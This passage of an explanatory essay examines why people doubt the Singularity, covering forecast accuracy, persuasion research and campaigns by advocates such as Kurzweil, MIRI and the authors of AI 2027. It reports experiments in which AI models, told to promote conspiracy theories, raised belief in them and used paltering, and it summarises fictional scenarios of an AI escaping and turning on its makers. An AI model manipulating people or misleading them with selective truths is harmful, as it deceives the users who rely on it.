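The participants who chose their own growth rate in Meikle's study can be defended in the same way. They said how much more intelligent computers "become" each year, and the survey then applied that rate for 50 years. Someone can consistently think that computers now improve by 50% a year and doubt that they will keep doing so until the 2060s. Some participants who seemed to reject their own assumptions may have been rejecting one that the survey had added.

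Specialists disagree about whether AI progress is exponential or about to level off. METR measures it by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can reliably complete. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* put the doubling time at five to seven months and described the habit of underestimating such growth as "exponential blindness". Its example was a preprint from University of Pennsylvania researchers, which argued that the trend was an S-curve about to level off. On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that fitted the exponential trend.

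*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and finds that the inflection point, after which growth slows, has already passed. It also proposes a more complex model that separates base capabilities from reasoning capabilities.

The simple version of this claim implies that the length of task AI can complete could at most double from the inflection point, because a logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling there. Other evidence since February has not looked like a plateau. For instance, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. That doesn't prove that growth is exponential, and everything observed so far is consistent with a later ceiling. But sceptics who said that the ceiling was very close now have less reason to think so.

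Even someone without the bias could not make a precise forecast from the trend, because a small difference in the assumed doubling time produces a large difference in the result, even if the trend continues. Over six years, the length of tasks grows about 1,250-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 22,000-fold if it doubles every five.

#### Which way have forecasters been wrong?

Experts have not usually predicted AI milestones too late, which suggests that underestimating growth is not the main source of error in thinking about AI. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later checked the results and found that the researchers had put six milestones too early and six too late.

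Epoch AI and two other groups examined more recent forecasts from 421 people, who predicted around the start of 2025 how AI would develop by the end of that year. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They were therefore much less sceptical than the public.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
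|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

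The forecasters were nearly right on two of the tests, too high on one and too low on two. They also overestimated public concern. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between those who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later.

Exponential growth bias is hard to detect in forecasts of test scores, however, because each test has a maximum score, and progress must slow as AI systems approach it. Revenue has no such ceiling, and the median revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but many forecasters also seem to have assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, in line with earlier trends, when it grew almost fivefold. Their forecasts assumed exponential growth but were still too low because the growth rate increased.

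## What does research on other disputed sciences say about changing minds?

If people doubt the Singularity because they misjudge fast growth or have only tried weak chatbots, the obvious remedy is to teach them more. Many scientists once hoped to settle public arguments over nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food the same way. Researchers have since tested teaching and several other ways of changing minds, mostly on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, where much can already be measured. The Singularity hasn't happened, so some of their results apply to it better than others.

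### Does knowledge bring agreement?

The deficit model is the view that people reject scientific claims because they lack information. It gained support in the 1980s, when surveys found that most Americans and Europeans knew little textbook science. If the model is right, people who know more about science should think better of it, and teaching should win over many of those who know less.

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, tested the first of these predictions with 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys included true-or-false quizzes, with items such as "all radioactivity is man-made", and questions about attitudes to science. After adjusting for age, sex and education, the researchers found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz had, on average, attitudes only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable.

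The link was stronger for science in general (0.14), but close to zero for GM food and slightly negative for environmental science. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted attitudes to GM food better than general knowledge did, though still weakly. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) later found a similar link (0.16) between knowledge and general attitudes to science in a survey of 144 countries, and it was positive in all of them except Morocco. But the quiz was crude, and one of its three questions was whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine.

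The main evidence against the deficit model is therefore the small size of the link. If a course raised someone's knowledge from average to the top sixth of the population, and the whole link of 0.14 were causal, their attitude to science would move from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The real effect may be even smaller, because people who already like science probably learn more of it.

The GM food result suggests that learning what current AI systems can do would affect opinions about AI more than a general course in computing would. But the surveys measured approval, not belief, and someone who learned more about AI could come to think the Singularity both more likely and more horrible.

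The deficit model also depends on somebody having the right answers. Nobody can yet check whether superintelligence will exist by 2035 the way anyone can look up whether all radioactivity is man-made. The economists who expect modest growth even if machines surpass people don't seem to lack information, and a lay sceptic who agrees with them may not lack it either.

### Group identity

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, take a science quiz and solve mathematical word problems. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried (the correlations were −0.05 for science and −0.09 for mathematics). The deficit model predicts the opposite, that people who know more science will be more worried.

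Values mattered far more. People who favoured social hierarchy and self-reliance rated the risk 3.15 on average, while people who favoured equality and collective responsibility rated it 7.4. People with higher science and mathematics scores worried slightly more in the egalitarian group (0.08) but slightly less in the hierarchical group (−0.12), so the two groups disagreed most among their highest scorers. The same was true of nuclear power.

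Kahan and colleagues explain this by the social consequences of holding a belief. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can affect her friendships. Coworkers may avoid an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming, or an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. On this account, both have good reason to agree with the people around them, and cleverer people are better at finding arguments for the shared view.

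*Book Review*, an online essay about the journalist David McRaney's *How Minds Change*, describes a case that fits the social part of this explanation. Charlie Veitch, a well-known conspiracy theorist, believed that the US government had planned the attacks of 11 September 2001. A BBC programme took him and several others who shared this belief to meet demolition experts and Pentagon officials. Only Veitch changed his mind. He had recently joined a different social circle, so he had less to lose, though his old allies attacked him and his family.

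The claim about cleverer people has held up less well. Its best-known support is a later experiment by Kahan's group, in which people read a table of results about a skin cream or gun control. People who were good with numbers usually read the table more accurately, but this advantage disappeared when the correct answer went against their politics. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five political topics in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, but skill with numbers helped them just as much when the answer went against their politics.

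To limit how much some participants could think, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, gave them 28 seconds to judge each argument about the climate while also remembering a pattern of dots. The others had unlimited time. Extra thinking brought people's judgments closer to what they already believed about the climate, but it did not strengthen the influence of their political party. Relying on prior beliefs in this way can be reasonable, because a stranger who contradicts most of what you know about a subject is probably wrong.

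Party divides American opinion on AI much less, as Politico's poll of Harris and Trump voters showed. So party loyalty probably doesn't explain much of the present doubt, although it could start to if one party took up the cause.

The argument about the personal consequences of a belief does apply to AI. An office worker's opinion about superintelligence will not affect when it arrives, but her colleagues may think she is a crank if she brings it up at lunch. Nobody has yet measured how much this affects people's views on AI, so any estimate is a guess.

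### Telling people what experts agree on

A consensus message supplies a single fact, such as that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Most people underestimate that figure. According to the "gateway belief model", correcting their estimate leads to small changes in their own beliefs and worries, which then increase their support for action.

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccines, found that a single message about the scientific consensus raised people's estimates of expert agreement by 0.55 standard deviations. It raised their belief in the scientific facts by only 0.12 standard deviations.

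*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest experiment, with 10,527 people. At the start, their guesses about the 97% figure averaged 12 points too low. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read an unrelated message (the control group), the 97% message, or a longer version adding that 88% of surveyed scientists who had written reports for the UN's climate panel considered climate change a crisis. The table shows how far each climate message moved the average answer relative to the control group, in standard deviations.

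| Outcome | 97% message | 97% and 88% message |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated expert agreement on human-caused climate change | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Belief that climate change is a crisis | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 0.02 |

An effect of 0.47 moves a person from the middle of the control group to about its 68th percentile, and an effect of 0.10 only to the 54th. The effect in the first row may be overstated, since someone who has just read "97%" can repeat it without believing it. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reanalyses this experiment and an American one, and argues that the messages do correct misperceptions.

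The message did not backfire among people on the political right or those who distrusted climate scientists. These groups corrected their estimates more than others did, mainly because they started further from the truth. But the researchers recruited participants online, and most had university degrees, so the sample doesn't represent the populations of their countries.

Results for other subjects are mixed. In a Spanish survey of 5,087 people, *When experts matter* found that consensus messages increased belief in the safety of GM organisms but had no effect on beliefs about vaccines. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that people who perceived more agreement among experts were more supportive of vaccination, but found no evidence that raising this perception increased their support. However, in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*,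 Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) increased vaccination among Czechs by telling them how many doctors trusted the vaccines.

Rival messages can greatly reduce these gains. Kahan doubts that laboratory results will hold in public debate, where people hear competing claims and care about their group's position. In an experiment described in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, people saw the consensus message alongside a real petition that denied there was any consensus. The petition cancelled most of the message's effect, but warning people about such misinformation beforehand preserved up to two-thirds of the effect.

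#### When the experts disagree

No advocate can honestly say that 97% of experts expect the Singularity soon. Experts disagree widely, for instance, about when AI could sustain itself, running its own mines, factories and robots without human help. Clark quotes two forecasts in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thinks it could happen within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

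The 27-country experiment suggests that an expert majority may not be enough to change minds. Adding the 88% figure did not increase worry, support for action or belief in a crisis. Većkalov and colleagues suggest this may be because people's guesses about the figure were already nearly right, or because 88% leaves too much room for doubt. If the second explanation is correct, a message about AI in which experts split 60 to 40 would be even less persuasive.

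Accurate news about expert opinion could also make people more sceptical. In 2018, Americans surveyed by Zhang and Dafoe expected high-level machine intelligence decades earlier than AI researchers did. An American who learned this and trusted the researchers should have become more doubtful that such machines would come soon.

Even if AI researchers agreed on when superintelligence would arrive, their agreement would be weaker evidence than that of climate scientists, who have temperature records and agree about something that is already happening. AI researchers can measure how capable today's systems are, but the date of superintelligence also depends on future discoveries, investment and laws. Experts on a technology may be poor judges of its timing, as Herbert Simon's failed forecasts suggest.

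It would still be honest and useful for an advocate to correct people who think that only cranks take superintelligence seriously. They are mistaken about what experts currently think, and the advocate can show this without claiming a consensus. The advocate should cite survey figures rather than a list of famous signatures. The petition against the climate consensus was also a list of signatures, and a list doesn't show how many experts declined to sign.

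### What conversation adds

In a conversation, a persuader can find out what each person doubts, whereas a printed message gives everyone the same reasons. Volunteers at the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed one conversational method, deep canvassing, after California banned same-sex marriage in 2008. As *Book Review* describes this family of techniques, the canvasser spends most of the time listening. She first puts the other person at ease and asks permission to discuss the subject. She asks what he believes and how confident he is on a scale of one to ten, then restates his view in her own words. Next she asks why his number isn't higher or lower, and repeats his reasons.

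The researchers Broockman and Kalla tested deep canvassing in Miami through conversations about transgender rights that lasted about ten minutes. According to McRaney, one in ten opponents changed their views after a single conversation, and the average shift was 10 points on a 101-point "feelings thermometer". That shift was larger than the change in American opinion of gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012.

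The Miami result concerns attitudes to people, and McRaney considers deep canvassing best suited to attitudes. For factual questions, such as whether ghosts exist, he recommends a related method called street epistemology, which examines how someone reached a belief and whether the reasons are sound. Street epistemology fits the Singularity better. A canvasser could ask a sceptic why she gives superintelligence two out of ten instead of one, and learn whether she doubts that it is possible or only that it will come soon. But a voter in Miami may know a transgender person or remember being treated unfairly himself, while nobody has any experience of superintelligence.

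#### Conversations with an AI

An AI can hold such conversations cheaply and with far more facts at hand. A 2024 experiment found that dialogues with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which suggests that facts can change minds. The deficit model may have failed because the facts it offered were too general to answer each person's own reasons.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, January 2026) reports that the same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory.

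The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when the AI argued for it, a difference in size small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o with its usual safeguards produced similar results. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% before the conversation to 99% after it. In both experiments, people thought the AI's arguments were better when it promoted the conspiracy.

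Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the conspiracy theory, but only 7% did when it argued for it. After a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. People persuaded of a conspiracy theory were not much more willing to post in support of it online, whereas those who had heard the case against it became much less willing. If people are as cautious about other odd-sounding claims, someone convinced by an argument about the Singularity may keep quiet about it.

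In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them stayed at about 11 points. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the AI would not argue for the theory. When it did, it still had 64% of its earlier effect. It was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

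Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 16 to 23 points when told to promote it. GPT-5.2 mostly produced arguments against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a model that does not follow such instructions, but not all had done so.

Clark describes another study, of 6,923 people, in which AI systems persuaded people more effectively than elite debaters and professional fundraisers did. The systems' main advantage was the amount of information they could supply. When the researchers limited them to human writing speed and length, coached debaters did equally well. Together with the conspiracy experiments, this suggests that information can change minds, but that the deficit model has a different fault, which is that people can't easily check during a conversation whether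 the information is true.

These methods would probably also work on beliefs about the Singularity, whether to strengthen or weaken them. But in the conspiracy experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, so the researchers knew which changes of mind were usually mistakes, and they could correct the AI's claims afterwards. Nobody can do either for a forecast about 2040. The participants had also chosen theories they were unsure about, so the results apply better to people who are unsure about the Singularity than to people who are certain that superintelligence is impossible.

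### Persuasion is not evidence

In the first conspiracy experiment, the AI moved people's beliefs by about 12 points whether it argued for the false side or the true one. So if a video about superintelligence makes viewers more or less convinced of a claim, that shift is no evidence of whether the claim is true. An advocate who tests ten messages and keeps the most persuasive one learns something about what persuades the audience, but the test provides no information about AI.

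Advocates who choose messages only by their effect will sometimes choose misleading ones, even if every sentence is true. An advocate could list AI's recent mathematical proofs and leave out its failures on Epoch AI's office tasks, and a sceptic could do the reverse. An honest persuader includes the facts that a well-informed opponent would mention first.

Honesty also requires advocates to admit that experts disagree, even if this weakens their message. They should keep how likely an event is separate from how bad it would be. A frightening description of extinction may worry people more, but it gives them no reason to think extinction more likely.

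*Book Review* argues that two-way conversation favours the truth because the persuader has to hear the other side and might change her own mind. McRaney adds that persuaders should first ask themselves why they want to change someone's mind. Hearing the other side is a good reason to prefer conversation to advertising, but it doesn't reliably protect people from being misled. Participants in the conspiracy experiments could also argue back, and the AI still misled them. It had far more material than they did, and their arguments couldn't change its instructions. A conversation is a fair test of a claim only if both people can check the facts and either could change their mind.

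An honest persuader can also offer predictions about the future that people can check later. An advocate who expects superintelligence by 2035 can say how likely he thinks it is, what AI should be able to do by 2028 if he is right, and which results would make him give up the forecast. A sceptic can do the same for the bottlenecks she expects. Neither has to accept the other's argument today, and by 2028 both will have some evidence about whose expectations were more accurate.

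## How have advocates put the case to the public?

Advocates of the Singularity have usually relied on their own sense of what would convince people, without running experiments first. Their message has changed a great deal in 25 years. Kurzweil offered readers growth curves and a longer life. Others tried to reason with sceptics, stopped using the word "Singularity", and argued about how strange they could sound without putting people off. Three recent attempts drew wide attention: a story that gives dates for its events, a book that predicts everyone's death, and an essay about losing one's job.

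### Growth curves and a promise

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, promised readers $40 trillion "just by reading this essay and understanding what it says". He admitted that authors will do almost anything to keep people's attention, but insisted he was serious. He then made his main complaint, that people expect the future to be much like the present.

In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Kurzweil said that people readily agree that technology is speeding up but forget this when they make predictions. When people told him that self-copying machines the size of molecules were a hundred years away, he agreed that this was true at today's rate of progress, but said that it would take only 25 years because progress is speeding up.

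The sum follows from his assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the whole first decade runs at twice today's rate, it produces 20 years of progress. The second decade, at four times today's rate, produces 40, and the next five years, at eight times, produce another 40, for a total of 100. But this calculation applies to each whole period a rate that is reached only at the end of a decade. If the rate rises smoothly from today's level, 25 years produce about 67 years of progress, and 100 years of progress take about 30.

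This argument is clever because the listener can keep her own estimate of how much work remains and only has to correct how fast she expects it to be done. But a sceptic who expects bottlenecks doubts that a general rate of progress applies to the invention in question.

Kurzweil also told people what they would gain from the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* he called human bodies "version 1.0", frail and prone to failure, and said the Singularity would give people power over their fates. On a question-and-answer page for the book, he promised tiny robots that would overcome pollution and poverty and greatly lengthen life, along with virtual worlds "like 'The Matrix'". The film was a poor example for reassuring readers, because its machines enslave humanity.

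Other experts tried to calm the fears that such films had raised. *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010) reports that a panel of the main professional association for AI suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Kurzweil reassured people that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us". The public therefore heard conflicting reassurances, with the panel saying that drastic change was unlikely and Kurzweil saying that it would happen and that people would enjoy it.

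Kurzweil has hardly changed his message since 2005, when he expected machines to match human intelligence within a quarter of a century. According to the publisher's summary of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he still expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and the Singularity to arrive in 2045.

### The trouble with Skynet

Advocates who thought superintelligence might kill everyone couldn't use Kurzweil's promises, and films had already made their warning sound like entertainment. In 2009 one of these advocates, Michael Anissimov, tried to make use of the association with films. He named a website *Terminator Salvation: Preventing Skynet*, after a new Terminator film, and filled it with serious essays on how to make AI friendly to humans.

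*Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet* (Roko, 2009) discussed the site. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum about rationality where many of Yudkowsky's readers met. Roko thought the link with fiction was probably unhelpful but the publicity was probably worth it. Roko had explained the danger to many clever people, and almost all of them had found a reason to do nothing. Roko suspected that most people copy the opinions around them instead of analysing an issue. For example, they unplug their phone chargers because this has become accepted, although it saves a trivial amount of power. One reader asked what good it would do to make people care about AI if they responded just as ineffectively.

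The most useful criticism came from derekz, a reader who had donated to Yudkowsky's organisation. In the comments on *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, derekz pointed out that everybody already knew AI might kill us, just as they knew a meteor might. Derekz said advocates still needed an argument that led from "conceivable" to "likely", even if it ended in a rough figure such as a 1% chance within 20 years. Another reader answered that the stakes were so high that a small probability was enough. That answer gives sceptics a reason to pay attention to the risk, but not to think the event more probable.

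A reader called jimmy tried the argument on two friends. One agreed that AI was a big deal, but jimmy expected that friend to do nothing differently. The other was terrified, decided he could not make a difference himself, and preferred to forget he had heard about it. This is only two people, but their reactions show why agreement, fear and action should be measured separately.

People in the thread also discussed honesty. derekz imagined a stage show in which a robot appeared to torture somebody. Roko didn't want to rule out "highly non rational methods of persuasion", but opposed telling a direct lie. That would still allow paltering (misleading people with true statements), which worked well for the AI in the conspiracy experiments.

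### A book for sceptics

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, the small non-profit that Yudkowsky had co-founded, attempted a longer and more careful argument. From 2011 he published *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, an online book of fifteen short chapters. Most of the first twelve are about how to think, and he doesn't devote a chapter to the intelligence explosion itself until the thirteenth.

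In *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, part of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser addressed people who already called themselves sceptics. He praised their rules, such as "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", but thought them too vague. He wanted readers to learn probability theory, decision theory and the psychology of bias before they judged claims about AI. This follows Yudkowsky's advice to go back several steps when explaining something unfamiliar. But readers who only want to know why machines would improve themselves must get through a lot of background first.

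Muehlhauser also told his own story. He had lost his Christian faith and become a popular atheist blogger when he read Good's paragraph about the ultraintelligent machine, which "ran me over like a train". He spent a week looking for counterarguments, found none that convinced him, and later moved to Berkeley to work on the problem. In *My Own Story*, part of Facing the Intelligence Explosion, he raised the obvious objection that he had swapped one cosmic mission for another. He conceded that facts about his psychology were some evidence about how far to trust him, and asked readers to treat what he wrote with plenty of scepticism.

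Seeing the worry discussed seems to have slightly reassured at least one reader who was wary of the subject. Another feared that people would take the book for a story of conversion to a new religion. On the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page*, a reader asked more than once who the book was for. Muehlhauser promised to answer later and wished he had more time to test the book on audiences.

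Muehlhauser made a shorter attempt in a guest post, *What Should Skeptics Believe about the Singularity?*, on the blog of the atheist writer Chris Hallquist. According to Hallquist, whom Carrier quotes, Muehlhauser wanted to lay out the claims so that sceptics could test them and reach their own conclusions, rather than to persuade them to agree with him.

One of Carrier's readers, who had worked in AI, wrote that its best results were isolated feats that needed endless human adjustment, and asked where the flying cars were. Another, a programmer, thought AI feasible and even probable, but expected slow, incremental progress. Muehlhauser's approach makes room for this kind of specific answer, which accepts one claim and rejects another.

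### Why some advocates dropped the word

By 2012 the Singularity Institute had begun to think its name was driving people away. *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, a LessWrong post, described a potential supporter who sent the institute's summary to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's growth curves, though the summary did not mention them. A friend in Britain avoided the word because people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental".

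The journalist John Horgan made the same mistake. He admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

Explaining the difference did not always help. One commenter on the naming post thought outsiders could dismiss the difference as a doctrinal squabble among people obsessed with technology curves. Another defended the name because it attracted clever people comfortable with odd ideas. Several liked the name "Center for AI Safety", which a different non-profit later adopted.

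In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Its official explanation was that Singularity University, an educational company Kurzweil had co-founded, had bought the institute's annual conference, and the two organisations had agreed on a new name to avoid confusion (MIRI 2013). But MIRI had also done market research, in which researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or partisan. Muehlhauser also dropped "Singularity" from the title of his book, originally *Facing the Singularity*.

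*Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* is a debate between the futurist George Dvorsky and Ramez Naam, the novelist who had doubted that AI was becoming more general. They agreed that machines could in principle become smarter than people, but Naam argued against the word "Singularity". He thought it implied a jump to infinity that nobody was defending. He also thought that its many meanings confused discussion, and that its religious overtones encouraged people to treat the Singularity as the answer to poverty, illness and climate change. He advised using more specific words.

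Dvorsky accepted this and suggested "Machine Intelligence Explosion" or "Superintelligent Digital Ecologies". Neither is likely to sound less strange to a newcomer. The advice is still good, because a specific phrase shows the listener which claim she is judging. But it can't make the claim more familiar, and advocates went on to argue about that.

### How strange should the message sound?

Many advocates would start with premises that people already accept, such as that computers are fast, store enormous amounts of information and beat the best humans at chess. An advocate can then argue that a machine that plans better than people could be hard to control, without mentioning self-improvement or the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary machine that destroys the world because somebody told it to make paperclips. A newcomer who hears about the paperclip maximiser first may dismiss the whole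 subject as silly and never hear the argument.

*Some Tools For Optimizing Our Media Use*, another LessWrong post, goes further and recommends making messages about AI seem consistent with what an audience already thinks and "smuggling" them in among other material, since people avoid media that don't suit their views. Starting from common ground is considerate if the advocate then states her conclusion, but if she hides it, her listeners can't judge what she is asking them to believe.

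The opposing view is that people persuaded of a milder claim will support only milder measures. For example, the claim that "AI could be hard to control and dangerous" is true of a chess robot that breaks a child's finger. Someone who accepts that claim might want an off switch on each product, which would do little against a superintelligence.

In 2023 MIRI turned to public communication, with a TED talk and an article in *TIME* that called for shutting down AI development. A year later, Duleba explained in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* why MIRI chose to state its full claim. MIRI wanted the major powers to halt the most advanced AI development worldwide, and believed politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative was everyone's death. Friendly advisers had told Duleba to be more diplomatic and not to waste credibility on being weird. She answered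 that plenty of organisations already offered a watered-down message, that audiences know when someone is manipulating them, and that a moderate message would not motivate such a drastic step.

MIRI acknowledged that its strategy might lead some people to stop listening or stop inviting its staff, and that the effectiveness of op-eds, podcasts and interviews was hard to measure. It also declined to build demonstrations of frightening AI, because it thought the most worrying abilities would appear too late to be demonstrated safely. If MIRI is right, sceptics who wait to see those abilities for themselves will wait too long. But without demonstrations, MIRI has to rely on argument, which sceptics can more easily doubt.

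The disagreement is partly about goals. The familiar premises are enough for someone who wants people to take AI a little more seriously. MIRI can start with the same premises but has to go beyond them.

### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It argues for "soon" and "fast" through a month-by-month story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that speed up its own research until they do nearly all of it. China steals one of the models. OpenBrain then finds signs that its newest system is working against it and has to decide whether to carry on. In one ending it races ahead and the AI kills almost everyone. In the other it slows down and a small group of people keeps control.

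Unlike Good's paragraph, the story shows readers how the loop might begin in an ordinary office. Long supplements explain the forecasts behind it. The organisation 80,000 Hours made a video version that drew millions of views, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, said in an interview that he had read the story.

Critics objected that vivid details make a story more believable but less probable, since each detail is another thing that has to come true. The title also suggested more certainty than the authors had. By the time the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's own median forecast had moved to 2028.

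The most detailed criticism came from titotal, a pseudonymous physicist who examined the model behind the dates. In one version of the model, the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the whole series takes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units, so the curve becomes infinite at that point, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. People who read only the story would not have known about this curve. titotal argued that there was too little evidence for a curve that affected the dates so much.

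### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its full claim, in September 2025. They wrote it as part of MIRI's strategy, which had called for a short, powerful book for general readers, with the finer points in an online supplement.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves well, but nobody can read its goals from the numbers. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who use contraception and like calorie-free sweeteners. In their view, a superintelligence would likewise pursue goals its makers did not intend. It would take the resources that people need to live, and people would lose the fight. They call for an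 international ban on building such a machine.

The book opens each chapter with a parable to make its argument easier to follow, and its middle section tells how a fictional AI called Sable escapes and wins. Unlike *AI 2027*, the book gives no date. It compares the problem to an ice cube in hot water, which will certainly melt although nobody can predict the path of each molecule. Leaving out a date protects the book from the objection that AI forecasts keep failing, but it doesn't answer sceptics who doubt that the Singularity will come soon.

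The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Some of its sharpest critics already took AI risk seriously. The philosopher William MacAskill thought its comparison with evolution was weak, because AI developers can examine and correct their systems in ways that evolution could not. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the book's case depends on a sudden leap in AI ability, which it hardly defends. If AI improves gradually, people may be able to learn from failures, though the book says they will have no such chance. The sudden leap is the "fast" claim again, and a lay reader could finish the book without noticing how much of the argument depends on it.

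### *Something Big Is Happening*

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, posted an essay on X in February 2026 that drew tens of millions of views. *Fortune* printed a shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), which never mentions the Singularity or superintelligence. Shumer wrote for "the people in my life" who don't work in technology, and his subject was their jobs.

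Shumer opened by recalling February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper because of a distant virus seemed to have spent too long on the internet. Three weeks later, the world had changed. He thought AI was now in the same "this seems overblown" phase and would become much bigger than Covid.

The comparison shows that a warning can sound absurd to sensible people and still be right. But readers remember February 2020 because that warning came true. Some people who prepared in 2005 for a bird flu pandemic that never arrived sounded much the same. A virus also spreads whether or not anyone wants it, while a law firm has to decide to use AI, pay for it and take responsibility for its mistakes. Shumer conceded that regulation and institutional inertia would slow some industries, so the pandemic, which changed life within weeks, is a poor model for them.

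Shumer's main evidence was his own work. He wrote that he could describe an app in plain English, leave for four hours and return to a finished product. He also cited a managing partner at a law firm who used AI for hours a day. These examples are good evidence that AI can do such things, but poor evidence of how often it fails, since Shumer chose them himself and gave no failure rates. He wrote "We're not making predictions" and said he was reporting what had already happened to people in technology, but "you're next", the part that mattered to his readers, was a prediction.

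Some of his claims can now be checked. He said that the debate about AI "hitting a wall" was over, and the autumn's mathematical results support him. He also told readers that if AI "kind of works" at a task today, they could be almost certain that it would do the task nearly perfectly in six months. OpenAI's research agents improved quickly over the following months, but in October they still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

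Critics, including Abram Brown of The Information, soon pointed out that Shumer had a concentrated economic interest in promoting AI. Shumer disclosed that he ran an AI company and invested in others, and he told readers to buy a subscription and follow him on X. Some of his other advice, such as building up savings and avoiding debt, earned him nothing. Brown also thought the comparison with Covid was misguided in an essay meant to encourage people to use AI, because the pandemic caused 7.1 million deaths and mass unemployment.

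The investor Will Manidis wrote that AI was "everywhere in consumption and almost nowhere in output", and that much of what companies bought was the experience of spending money on it. He granted that the models also do real work. His objection challenges Shumer's evidence, because a person can feel far more productive without producing much more that anyone wants.

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right*, accepted that AI completes complex work at record speed. They objected to the fear in Shumer's essay, which they thought would make people defensive and push legislators to restrict AI. They also thought Shumer contradicted himself by claiming that a few hundred researchers were shaping the future while describing how he built apps from a few sentences, which anyone could do. But people can use a tool freely without having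 any say in what its makers build next. Both writers are fellows or staff of the Abundance Institute and argue for fewer limits on AI, so they too have an interest in how the public feels about it. They mostly criticise the essay's likely effect on readers, which leaves open whether Shumer was right. Shumer later said that he hadn't meant to scare people.

### What millions of views can show

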